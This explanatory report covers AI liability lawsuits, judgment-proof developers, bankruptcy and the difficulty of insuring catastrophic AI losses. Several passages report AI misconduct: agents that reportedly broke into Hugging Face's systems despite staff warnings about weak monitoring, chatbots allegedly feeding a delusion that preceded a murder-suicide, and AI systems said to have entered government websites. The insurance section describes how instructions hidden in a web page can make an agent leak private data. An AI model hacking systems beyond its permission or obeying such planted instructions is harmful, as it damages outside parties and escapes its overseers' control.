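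Most of these people were users, but Suzanne Adams was not. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The bank that manages her estate is suing OpenAI in a California court, and his estate is suing separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue. The judge decided only that the two cases could run side by side, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

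The Florida State University cases are a clearer test of liability for crime. Victims' families say that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If OpenAI wins on the factual-information argument, other developers will be less likely to be held liable for misuse that relies on facts a criminal could find elsewhere.

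A state can sue without finding any one person who suffered a large loss. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports that the complaint covers harms ranging from violence and suicide to users losing "critical thinking skills". The "billions" in the table is the attorney general's own estimate of what the defendants might owe. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character.AI.

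### Pirated books and false statements

Copyright law covers some of the financial losses that negligence law does not. In Bartz, the judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled, agreeing to pay roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. Authors didn't have to show what they had lost, because the statute lets a court award at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The possible damages therefore ran from about $360 million to $72 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. Because the authors' claims were identical, they were easy to combine in one class action.

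People harmed by a false statement have more to prove. A defamation claimant normally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging claim to someone else and was at fault for doing so. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that Google's AI search results falsely reported that the state attorney general had sued it. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) values the contracts the company says it lost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the damages it wants. Customers who cancelled told the company what they had read, so it has better evidence of harm than most victims of a rumour.

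ChatGPT told a journalist that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's suit in May 2025. One reason, according to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, was that the journalist hadn't trusted the claim and quickly found that it was untrue.

Google has since lost some early rulings. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's case go ahead. James Keene, a former FBI operative, also got part of his case past a motion to dismiss in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that Google kept repeating falsehoods about him long after he complained. If he can prove that, Google will struggle to call the statements an innocent mistake.

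### Why Section 230 may not help

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone lies about Wolf River on a forum, the company can sue the writer but not the forum. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines to include anyone who helped create the information. When the lie comes from an AI model, no user has written it, and the company that runs the model seems to be at least one of the lie's creators.

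An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's text, much as a search engine shows extracts from web pages. This argument is most convincing when the model quotes a page accurately. Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that the article contained no such claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text goes beyond what Section 230 protects, but a remark at a hearing doesn't bind other courts.

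Section 230 would be even less of an obstacle to the baker's claim. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that it protects website owners from claims over users' posts and does not cover software in general. It would not apply to a boiler controller, which doesn't publish anything.

A Munich court reached a similar view of AI search results under German law. In June 2026 it treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements and ordered Google to stop spreading false ones. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal.

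### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not file it. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which bans knowingly entering someone else's computer system without permission. An AI agent probably can't "know" anything in the legal sense, so LASST has to connect the Hugging Face break-in to people. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI staff caused the access knowingly or "in willful blindness".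 The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring could be important witnesses.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't simply blame its agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, on which LASST relies. The law removes only that defence, and OpenAI can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

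LASST's position is weaker than Hugging Face's would have been. The agents didn't attack LASST, which says it was harmed by having to divert staff to inform regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST may be able to sue under the state's unfair competition law. But that law doesn't give private claimants damages, so if LASST wins, OpenAI may have to change how it tests models but won't have to pay for the harm. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes OpenAI as calling the suit "completely without merit".

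Florida has used the same events in its own case. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state's request for immediate restrictions on OpenAI cited AI systems that had hacked outside servers and entered government websites.

### What statutes add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic will owe SpaceX more than that for every 15 minutes of computing once Anthropic has all the capacity. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

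Neither law lets the baker sue a developer for violating it, so her compensation still depends on tort law. The published frameworks could help her argue that a developer was careless if it promised a test and skipped it. But another California law, SB 243, lets injured users of companion chatbots sue the operator for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Two bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would settle the question that Ramakrishnan says state courts have left open. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models,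 if the developers publish certain information about how the models work. This would shift some of the risk of relying on a model from the developer to the doctor.

President Trump has also pushed for weaker state rules. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, he ordered officials in December 2025 to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't abolish state tort law, but an act of Congress could override much of it.

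The European Union has done more for victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a European baker could sue the developer as well as the company that built the controller.

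She still couldn't recover the cost of her ovens, because the directive covers her injuries but excludes property used only for work. The café opposite would get nothing under the directive. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This could be a large exception for a new kind of disaster.

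The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and by presuming in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because EU governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Claims that fall outside the product directive, such as those for most businesses' losses, still depend on each country's own law.

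### Harms that rarely reach a court

Some harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. A person who loses $30 because of a chatbot's mistake won't hire a lawyer, even if ten million others have lost the same amount. Class actions can help when the claims are alike, as with the pirated books, but people who get bad advice usually get different advice and act on it in different ways. If chatbots weaken users' critical thinking, as Florida alleges, it would be hard even to establish who had lost what.

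Other victims have large losses but can't trace them to a developer. Suppose criminals normally carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year on hospitals, each costing $10 million, and a carelessly released model enables 40 more. The developer has caused $400 million of harm. But any one hospital can show only a 29 percent chance (40 out of 140) that the model enabled its attack, and it has to show more than 50 percent. All 140 hospitals therefore lose, and the developer pays nothing. If the model enabled 150 extra attacks, the chance would be 60 percent, and if courts accepted the statistics as proof, the developer would have to pay for all 250.

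Courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken sue its manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills. Each company paid according to its share of the market. That was fair because the pills were identical, but AI models differ from one another. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have records of what the criminals asked, but there may be no record if they downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

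Making a developer pay is even harder when the parties are in different countries. The hospital may be in Kenya, the criminals in Russia and the developer in California. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that researchers have worked much more on preventing AI harm than on deciding who should compensate victims, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

The worst disasters may leave no working court, or nobody to bring a claim. A developer's expected damages from such a disaster are zero under every liability rule. If the disaster doesn't happen, the developer also owes nothing for having taken the risk, because tort law generally compensates people for injuries, not for having been in danger.

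Anyone who wants a court to deal with such a risk therefore has to sue before the harm occurs. Four nonprofits tried this on 12 November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports their argument that the companies have no realistic way to stop catastrophes that their own executives predict. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop*, the nonprofits want a judge to forbid all five companies from developing or releasing new models. The judge would have to weigh a disaster that hasn't happened against the benefits of models that don't yet exist. According to Shavell, courts usually avoid this kind of judgment even in negligence cases.

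## When damages exceed what a developer can pay

Victims who sue after a disaster and win can collect only what the developer has. A company that can't pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Even a company with $100 billion is judgment-proof if it causes $200 billion in harm.

### Why limited assets mean less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this changes a company's choice of how careful to be. In the earlier model, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *L* the harm it would do. But a company with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*, so under strict liability it minimises

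*x + p(x)* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*).

Suppose an accident would do $200 billion of harm, and its chance is *p(x)* = 0.01*e*^(−2*x*), where *x* is the developer's spending on care in billions of dollars. The chance is 1 percent without any care, and every $350 million spent roughly halves it. The total cost to society is *x* + 2*e*^(−2*x*), which is lowest when 4*e*^(−2*x*) = 1, or at about $690 million of care. A company with $100 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so its condition is 2*e*^(−2*x*) = 1 and it spends only about $350 million. A company with $50 billion spends nothing, because the first dollar of care saves it only a dollar in expected damages and later dollars save less.

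| Company's assets | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Damages the company expects to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion or more | $0.69 billion | 0.25% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.35 billion | 0.5% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $0 | 1% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |

All three companies expect to pay the same damages, but the poorest does four times as much harm as the richest and is more willing to release. If a release would earn $800 million before the costs of care and damages, the richest company would not release, because those costs would be $1.19 billion. The poorest would release, because its costs would be $500 million, and society would lose $1.2 billion on average.

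Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. In this example, if a court set the standard of care at $0.69 billion, any company with more than about $74 billion would meet it. This is an argument for negligence when losses are very large, provided the court can tell whether a developer met the standard.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that victims can't collect money a company has already spent on care. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, so in theory it could even take too much care. The effect hardly matters for rare accidents. In the example, it raises spending on care by the company with $100 billion by less than $1 million.

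A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the company with $50 billion bought cover for the whole $200 billion, three-quarters of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims.

Trout cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental damage. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas drillers in Texas after the state made it harder for them to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small drillers produced less and did less environmental damage. Drilling accidents are far more common than AI disasters, though, so drillers had a clearer idea of what they might owe than AI developers do.

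### What shareholders can lose

Victims usually can't collect the shortfall from the company's owners. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but not their houses or other investments. This rule lets people invest in a company without watching everything it does. It also lets them keep all the profit from a risk while bearing only part of the loss.

Suppose a company with $50 billion can launch a product that has a 99 percent chance of earning $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Its shareholders gain $490 million on average, because the most they can lose is $50 billion. The victims lose $1.5 billion on average, even after collecting everything the company has.

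Limited liability also protects a parent company from the debts of its subsidiaries. SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, but someone with a claim against xAI wouldn't automatically have a claim on SpaceX's assets. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay, but usually only when the owner has abused the arrangement, for example by mixing the two companies' money. Shavell points out that making owners pay reduces risk if they have assets of their own and can control what the company does. A parent such as SpaceX could exercise that control, unlike someone with ten shares in Anthropic.

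Shareholders have the least to lose when a company is already close to failing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its computing commitments if demand nears saturation. If that happened, a risky release might be the shareholders' best chance of recovering their money, and a lawsuit could take little that they weren't about to lose anyway.

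A healthy company has more to lose than the basic model assumes. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If the main threat to the company is a lawsuit, as it is for a profitable company with few rivals, its owners may want even more care than society does. If the main threat is low profit, as it is for a start-up running out of money, they will want less care than the basic model predicts, because spending on safety brings failure closer.

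### What developers could pay at the end of 2026

In 2025 Trout assessed whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure as roughly the most that private insurance could cover, because the largest companies combine several policies worth a few billion dollars each. He concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might be an exception because it might be able to raise more money, and he was unsure about OpenAI.

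Both companies have become much richer since then. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 on thezvi. Only two non-bank US companies had more, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*, and one of them was Google's parent, Alphabet. The offering raised $81 billion, but some of that went to selling shareholders, so Anthropic had at most about $213 billion afterwards.

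OpenAI's figures come from press reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts its cash and securities at more than $73 billion, and cash.ch's *Presse* (2026) gives more than $100 billion for the end of September. OpenAI was spending more than it earned in between, so the increase must have come from investors or lenders. The increase may not last, because The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027.

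Investors valued the French developer Mistral, a smaller company, at €11.7 billion (about $14 billion) in September 2025, but it had far less than that in cash.

| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion? | Could it pay $200 billion? | Could it pay $2 trillion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes | Probably, over several years | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Only by using nearly all its cash or finding new investors | No, its cash would cover about a tenth |
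| OpenAI | Yes | Only with new investors, since its cash would cover about half | No, its cash would cover about a twentieth |
| Mistral | No | No | No |

On these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI would now easily pass Trout's test. The $200 billion case is harder to judge. Anthropic might have enough cash to pay, but it would then have almost nothing left for the roughly $70 billion it owes within a year, mostly for computing.

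New investors would help only if they thought the business was worth more than the claims against it. cash.ch puts Anthropic's market value after its listing at about $1.5 trillion. To raise $200 billion from new shareholders, the company would have to keep at least 13 percent of that value after the accident. It might keep that much if customers blamed a single faulty model, but not if the government banned its products.

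OpenAI has the same problem. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and then another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The $11 billion was part of a round that OpenAI had reportedly cut from $30 billion to $20 billion. Those investors were buying a share of future growth, and fewer people would want to supply $200 billion to pay for a past accident.

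More time to pay would help a company whose business survives. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion, which it paid over many years, partly by selling assets. BP's oil fields were still valuable after the spill. But much of an AI developer's value is in its algorithms and staff, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft within days of the board dismissing Sam Altman.

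A government could require developers to have enough assets to cover the full harm they might cause before they release anything, but this would exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate. In the first example, the expected harm from a release is at most $2 billion, so a company without $200 billion could still do more good than harm. Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. For frontier AI, a high minimum would also leave the market to a few very large companies.

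### Who else would claim the money

If a developer went bankrupt in the United States, victims would share its assets with other creditors. Secured lenders would be paid first, from the property that backs their loans. Legal costs and some wages and taxes would come next. Victims would then normally share what remained with suppliers and unsecured lenders, in proportion to what each was owed, before shareholders received anything.

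Computing suppliers could have very large claims against a bankrupt developer. Anthropic, for example, can't freely cancel most of its roughly $900 billion in commitments. A supplier usually couldn't claim the full price of a cancelled contract, because it could rent the machines to someone else. But an AI disaster might reduce demand for computing everywhere, and then suppliers would recover less from new customers and claim more from the developer.

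Suppose a developer has $130 billion when it goes bankrupt. Secured lenders take $30 billion. The suppliers as a group are owed $200 billion, and so are the victims. The remaining $100 billion pays 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $50 billion. If the suppliers had been owed nothing, the victims would have received $100 billion.

Lenders can protect themselves by asking for collateral or charging higher interest. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5 percent. Accident victims never agreed to become creditors, so they had no chance to set terms. A developer that fears large claims also has a reason to borrow against its data centres and pay the cash to shareholders, which would leave less for victims. Courts can reverse some of these payments if the company was already insolvent. If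 victims ranked ahead of secured lenders, lenders would have more reason to ask about safety, but loans would cost more.

Victims may also have to wait years. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, after its equipment had started several deadly wildfires. It agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for the victims, half of it in its own shares, and the trust eventually paid about 70 cents on the dollar. If an AI developer reached a similar settlement, the victims' compensation would depend partly on the commercial success of its later models.

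### Whether inability to pay is the main problem

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks developers would take too little care mainly because they could not pay for all the damage they might cause. Trout used to agree. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he argued that liability alone would not make developers careful enough because they are "judgment-proof to an extent". By 2025, to his own surprise, he had come to think that competition and overconfidence mattered more.

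One reason is that $20 billion isn't much to the largest developers. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. OpenAI now has more than either sum, so its recent history is a rough test of that guess. It reportedly put release dates ahead of better monitoring in 2026, as its critics say it did when it had less money, but it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Having more money has not clearly made it more or less careful.

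Overconfidence is a separate problem. Trout argues that founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic, and that venture capital rewards those who take large risks. If so, the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of the winner's curse. Companies soon learn from common accidents that they were too optimistic, but they can underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for years without finding out.

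In Shavell's model, overconfidence and lack of money have the same effect. A company with $200 billion that believes the danger is a quarter of its true size spends nothing on care, just like a company with $50 billion that knows the true risk. Giving the second company more money would solve the problem, but the first can already pay for the whole accident, and more money wouldn't change what it believes.

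Trout's $20 billion test suits his purpose of finding out what insurance could improve, but we can't use it to judge larger losses. For those, how much a developer would spend on care depends on whether we count only its cash or its whole value. For a $2 trillion accident, the best amount to spend on care in the example is $1.84 billion. A company that could lose only $213 billion in cash would spend $0.72 billion. But bankruptcy would cost Anthropic's shareholders the whole $1.5 trillion their shares are worth, and a company that took all of that into account would spend $1.70 billion.

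Trout's later view about deterrence therefore holds up fairly well for the richest developers, even for losses far above $20 billion. It depends on whether the people in charge care about the company's whole value, which Anthropic's founders may not, since they can sell nearly all their shares without losing control. The view doesn't hold for a company like Mistral, which in this model would spend nothing to prevent either a $200 billion or a $2 trillion accident. Even if the fear of losing $1.5 trillion made Anthropic careful, the company could lose that value in a disaster, so victims might collect little of it.

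### Expecting a government rescue

A developer may also take less care because it expects the government to pay for part of a disaster. Economists call this charity hazard. According to Trout, it requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry the government considers essential. He considers the first condition met and the second increasingly likely.

In the first example, a company with $100 billion spends $350 million on care. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government will pay its damages, it has only $50 billion at stake on average, so it spends nothing. By contrast, a promise to compensate victims for whatever the company can't pay would protect them without reducing what the company could lose.

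In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government guarantee the company's loans. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI, The ‘Bailout,’ and The Likely Path Forward*, reports that she walked back the suggestion and that the White House ruled it out. He also describes how OpenAI's deals have tied it to other large companies and the wider economy, which would make it harder for a government to let it fail.

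A government that rules out a rescue before a crisis may still carry one out during it. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later. The government took almost 80 percent of AIG, so shareholders lost most of their money, but AIG's lenders and trading partners received what they were owed. If people expected an AI developer to be rescued on those terms, its shareholders would still have a reason to fear a disaster, but its lenders and computing suppliers would have less reason to ask about safety before signing a contract.

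Help can also take less obvious forms, such as emergency services, cheap loans and new government contracts. Trout's brief look at Deepwater Horizon suggests that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but received little lasting charity. He also points out that a disaster could lead to harsh regulation instead of a bailout, and that the more a developer expects one, the less it should expect the other. A government that used a developer's AI models for defence might still do some of both, keeping the developer in business while forbidding it to release anything new.

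## Why insurers struggle to price catastrophic AI losses

A developer that couldn't pay for a $200 billion accident could in principle insure against it, and so pay for part of the risk through yearly premiums instead of leaving it to the victims. Insurers still sell hurricane cover even though Hurricane Katrina cost them about $65 billion in 2005, so size alone doesn't make a loss uninsurable. But they have more than a century of storm records, and a hurricane that hits New Orleans doesn't damage Chicago, so premiums from one city can pay for losses in the other. For AI, they have only a few years of incident reports, and businesses in both cities may be using the same model, so one fault could cause losses in both at once.

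### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers still judge whether they can cover a risk using a list of conditions that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025) tested generative AI against nine conditions from the list and found the worst problems in three: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the policyholder and the insurer know. It calls its scoring subjective. CSIS interprets the results as showing that generative AI fails three conditions and strains five more.

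Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce the list to six conditions:

- The loss happens by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how much it would cost.
- Losses strike policyholders independently of one another.
- The largest possible loss has a ceiling.
- There is a price that both the insurer and the customer would accept.
- The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose, or stop taking care once it has insurance.

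They then score particular AI threats against these conditions.

| Threat | Conditions it partly meets | Conditions it fails | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model makes up facts (hallucination) | None | None | Insurable |
| A model gets worse as the world changes (drift) | None | None | Insurable |
| Biased decisions | Estimation, independence, price | None | Insurable, with controls |
| Attacks that run up a firm's computing bill | All except independence | None | Unpriced |
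| Staff using AI tools without permission | Chance, estimation, ceiling, price | No intent | A deliberate act by employees |
| AI agents whose design exposes data to theft | Chance, estimation, price, no intent | None | Needs a safer design first |
| False claims to investors about a firm's AI | Chance, estimation | Price, no intent | Excluded as deliberate |
| Failure of a model that many firms use | Estimation | Independence, ceiling, price | Losses pile up across policyholders |

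Most of these are ordinary business risks, and only the last fails the independence condition. But the scores are judgements about types of threat, and no AI insurer has published enough claims data to check them. The products on sale don't show whether the scores are right either. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products advertise cover for drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three cover fraud using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people), the most common type of recent incident.

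The first and last rows of the table can also describe the same fault. Suppose an update causes a model to invent drug doses. If only one clinic uses the model, its insurer faces an ordinary hallucination claim, but if ten thousand clinics use it, their insurers face the failure of a shared model. An insurer examining one clinic can't tell which kind of risk it is taking on.

Insurance is meant for losses that may not happen, but the way companies set up some AI agents can make a loss almost certain. An agent may be able to read private data, take in untrusted material such as web pages, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, because a criminal can hide instructions in a web page for the agent to send him the data. Filters catch about 95 percent of known attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through,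 a criminal who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Leung and colleagues therefore want the company to remove one of the agent's three abilities before anyone prices the risk.

Insurers struggle to charge each customer the right price when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5 percent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone at least $10,000 a year, the average expected loss. Careful customers then pay at least twice their own expected loss, so some of them leave. If they all leave, an insurer charging $10,000 loses $5,000 a year on average per remaining customer until it raises the price to $15,000. Insurers call this adverse selection. The Geneva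 Association found signs of it in a survey where businesses that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure were keener to buy cover.

The information gap between insurer and policyholder is probably widest when the policyholder is a frontier developer. For a business that only uses a shared model, the model's failure meets the last of the six conditions because the business can't control what the developer does. The developer can control its own actions, and it has the test results. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring in 2026, and an insurer would have had no obvious way to find out. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers demand audits, outside certification and regular reports, though its contributor from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine notes that certification for AI systems is still immature.

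### What incident reports leave out

Car insurers estimate their costs from millions of past accidents. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, which makes 20 developer-years. Even if each developer had a 14 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. On this evidence alone, an insurer can't confidently rule out any yearly chance below 14 percent. For a policy that would pay $20 billion if one developer caused a catastrophe, the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to $2.8 billion a year. To rule out yearly chances above 0.1 percent with the same confidence, an insurer would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

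AI models also change while insurers are collecting claims data on them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by 37 people from insurers, universities and AI companies, estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The report concludes that an insurer can't follow the usual course of selling a little cover, collecting claims data and then expanding, because the data would describe models that customers no longer use.

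Smaller AI incidents are common enough to count. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and the policy documents that insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common harm in the incidents, but most often the lawsuits were about intellectual property, so an insurer that set its prices by counting incidents would misjudge even its ordinary claims. The filings come from the "admitted" market, where the state licenses insurers. Large or unusual risks often go to a separate market with looser rules, so the filings probably omit some of the biggest AI policies.

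Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who used four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Reported cases grew by 29.7 to 62.2 percent a year, depending on the database. Over five years, the slowest rate would multiply the number of cases by 3.7 and the fastest by 11, so an insurer's forecast would depend heavily on which database it used.

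Eling warns that none of the figures is an estimate of insurance losses. They also reflect wider use of AI and changes in what people report and what each database covers. If reports rise by 62 percent in a year while the use of AI quadruples, the number of reports per use falls by about 60 percent. By that measure AI has become safer, even though more incidents were reported. Such growth in use is plausible, since Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, though spending is only a rough guide to use.

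One of Eling's results looks more useful for setting prices. In an OECD database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for AI systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. But systems without oversight may do work that is more dangerous in any case, such as driving, so an insurer would need to compare systems doing the same job before giving supervised ones a discount.

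Insurers can partly make up for missing claims data by using test results. Trout and colleagues suggest treating a model's scores on realistic tasks as "quasi-actuarial data". If an agent fails 3 of 1,000 test tasks and a typical failure costs $2,000, a customer that runs 50,000 tasks a year should expect to lose about $300,000. This is a sensible way to price frequent mistakes, but it doesn't work for catastrophes. Testers can't run a disaster a thousand times to estimate how likely it is, and both its likelihood and its cost may depend on people outside the test, such as criminals. EconoFact similarly warns that past data are a weak guide to the most important future AI losses.

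### How correlation defeats pooling

Even an insurer that knew each customer's exact odds of a loss could go bankrupt if many customers had losses at the same time. Suppose it covers *N* firms, each with a chance *p* of losing an amount *L* in a year. Their expected total loss for the year is *NpL*, which is $100 million for 10,000 firms that each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million.

How far a year's total typically strays from that average depends on the correlation between any two firms' losses, *ρ*. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if either all the firms lose or none does. The standard deviation of the total is

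*L* × √(*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]).

| Correlation between any two firms | Expected total | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.001 | $100 million | $33 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $100 million | $315 million |
| 1 | $100 million | About $1 billion |

A correlation of 0.001 between firms' losses would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two firms, but it more than triples the standard deviation of the insurer's total payout, because each firm's loss is linked to those of 9,999 others. At a correlation of 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10 billion in the remaining year.

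Adding customers solves the problem only if their losses are independent. If an insurer covers a million firms instead of 10,000, the expected total loss is $10 billion. With independent losses, the standard deviation falls from 10 percent of the expected total to about 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.1 between firms' losses, it stays at about 315 percent however many more firms join.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between firms' losses can expose an insurer to a year of losses far above the average. That correlation could arise if all 10,000 firms use one model, which has a serious fault in one year out of 200. In that year, 45 percent of the firms lose $1 million each, and in every other year only 0.78 percent do. The insurer pays about $78 million in a normal year and $4.5 billion in the faulty one, which still averages $100 million a year.

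If the insurer charges each firm $13,000, as in the earlier pooling example, it collects $130 million and keeps about $52 million in a normal year, before expenses. The loss in a faulty year would exceed 80 years of those gains. But there is a 78 percent chance that the first 50 years pass without a faulty one, and during that time the insurer would seem, from its records, to be charging too much. A competitor looking at the same records might offer a lower price.

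### Depending on the same few models

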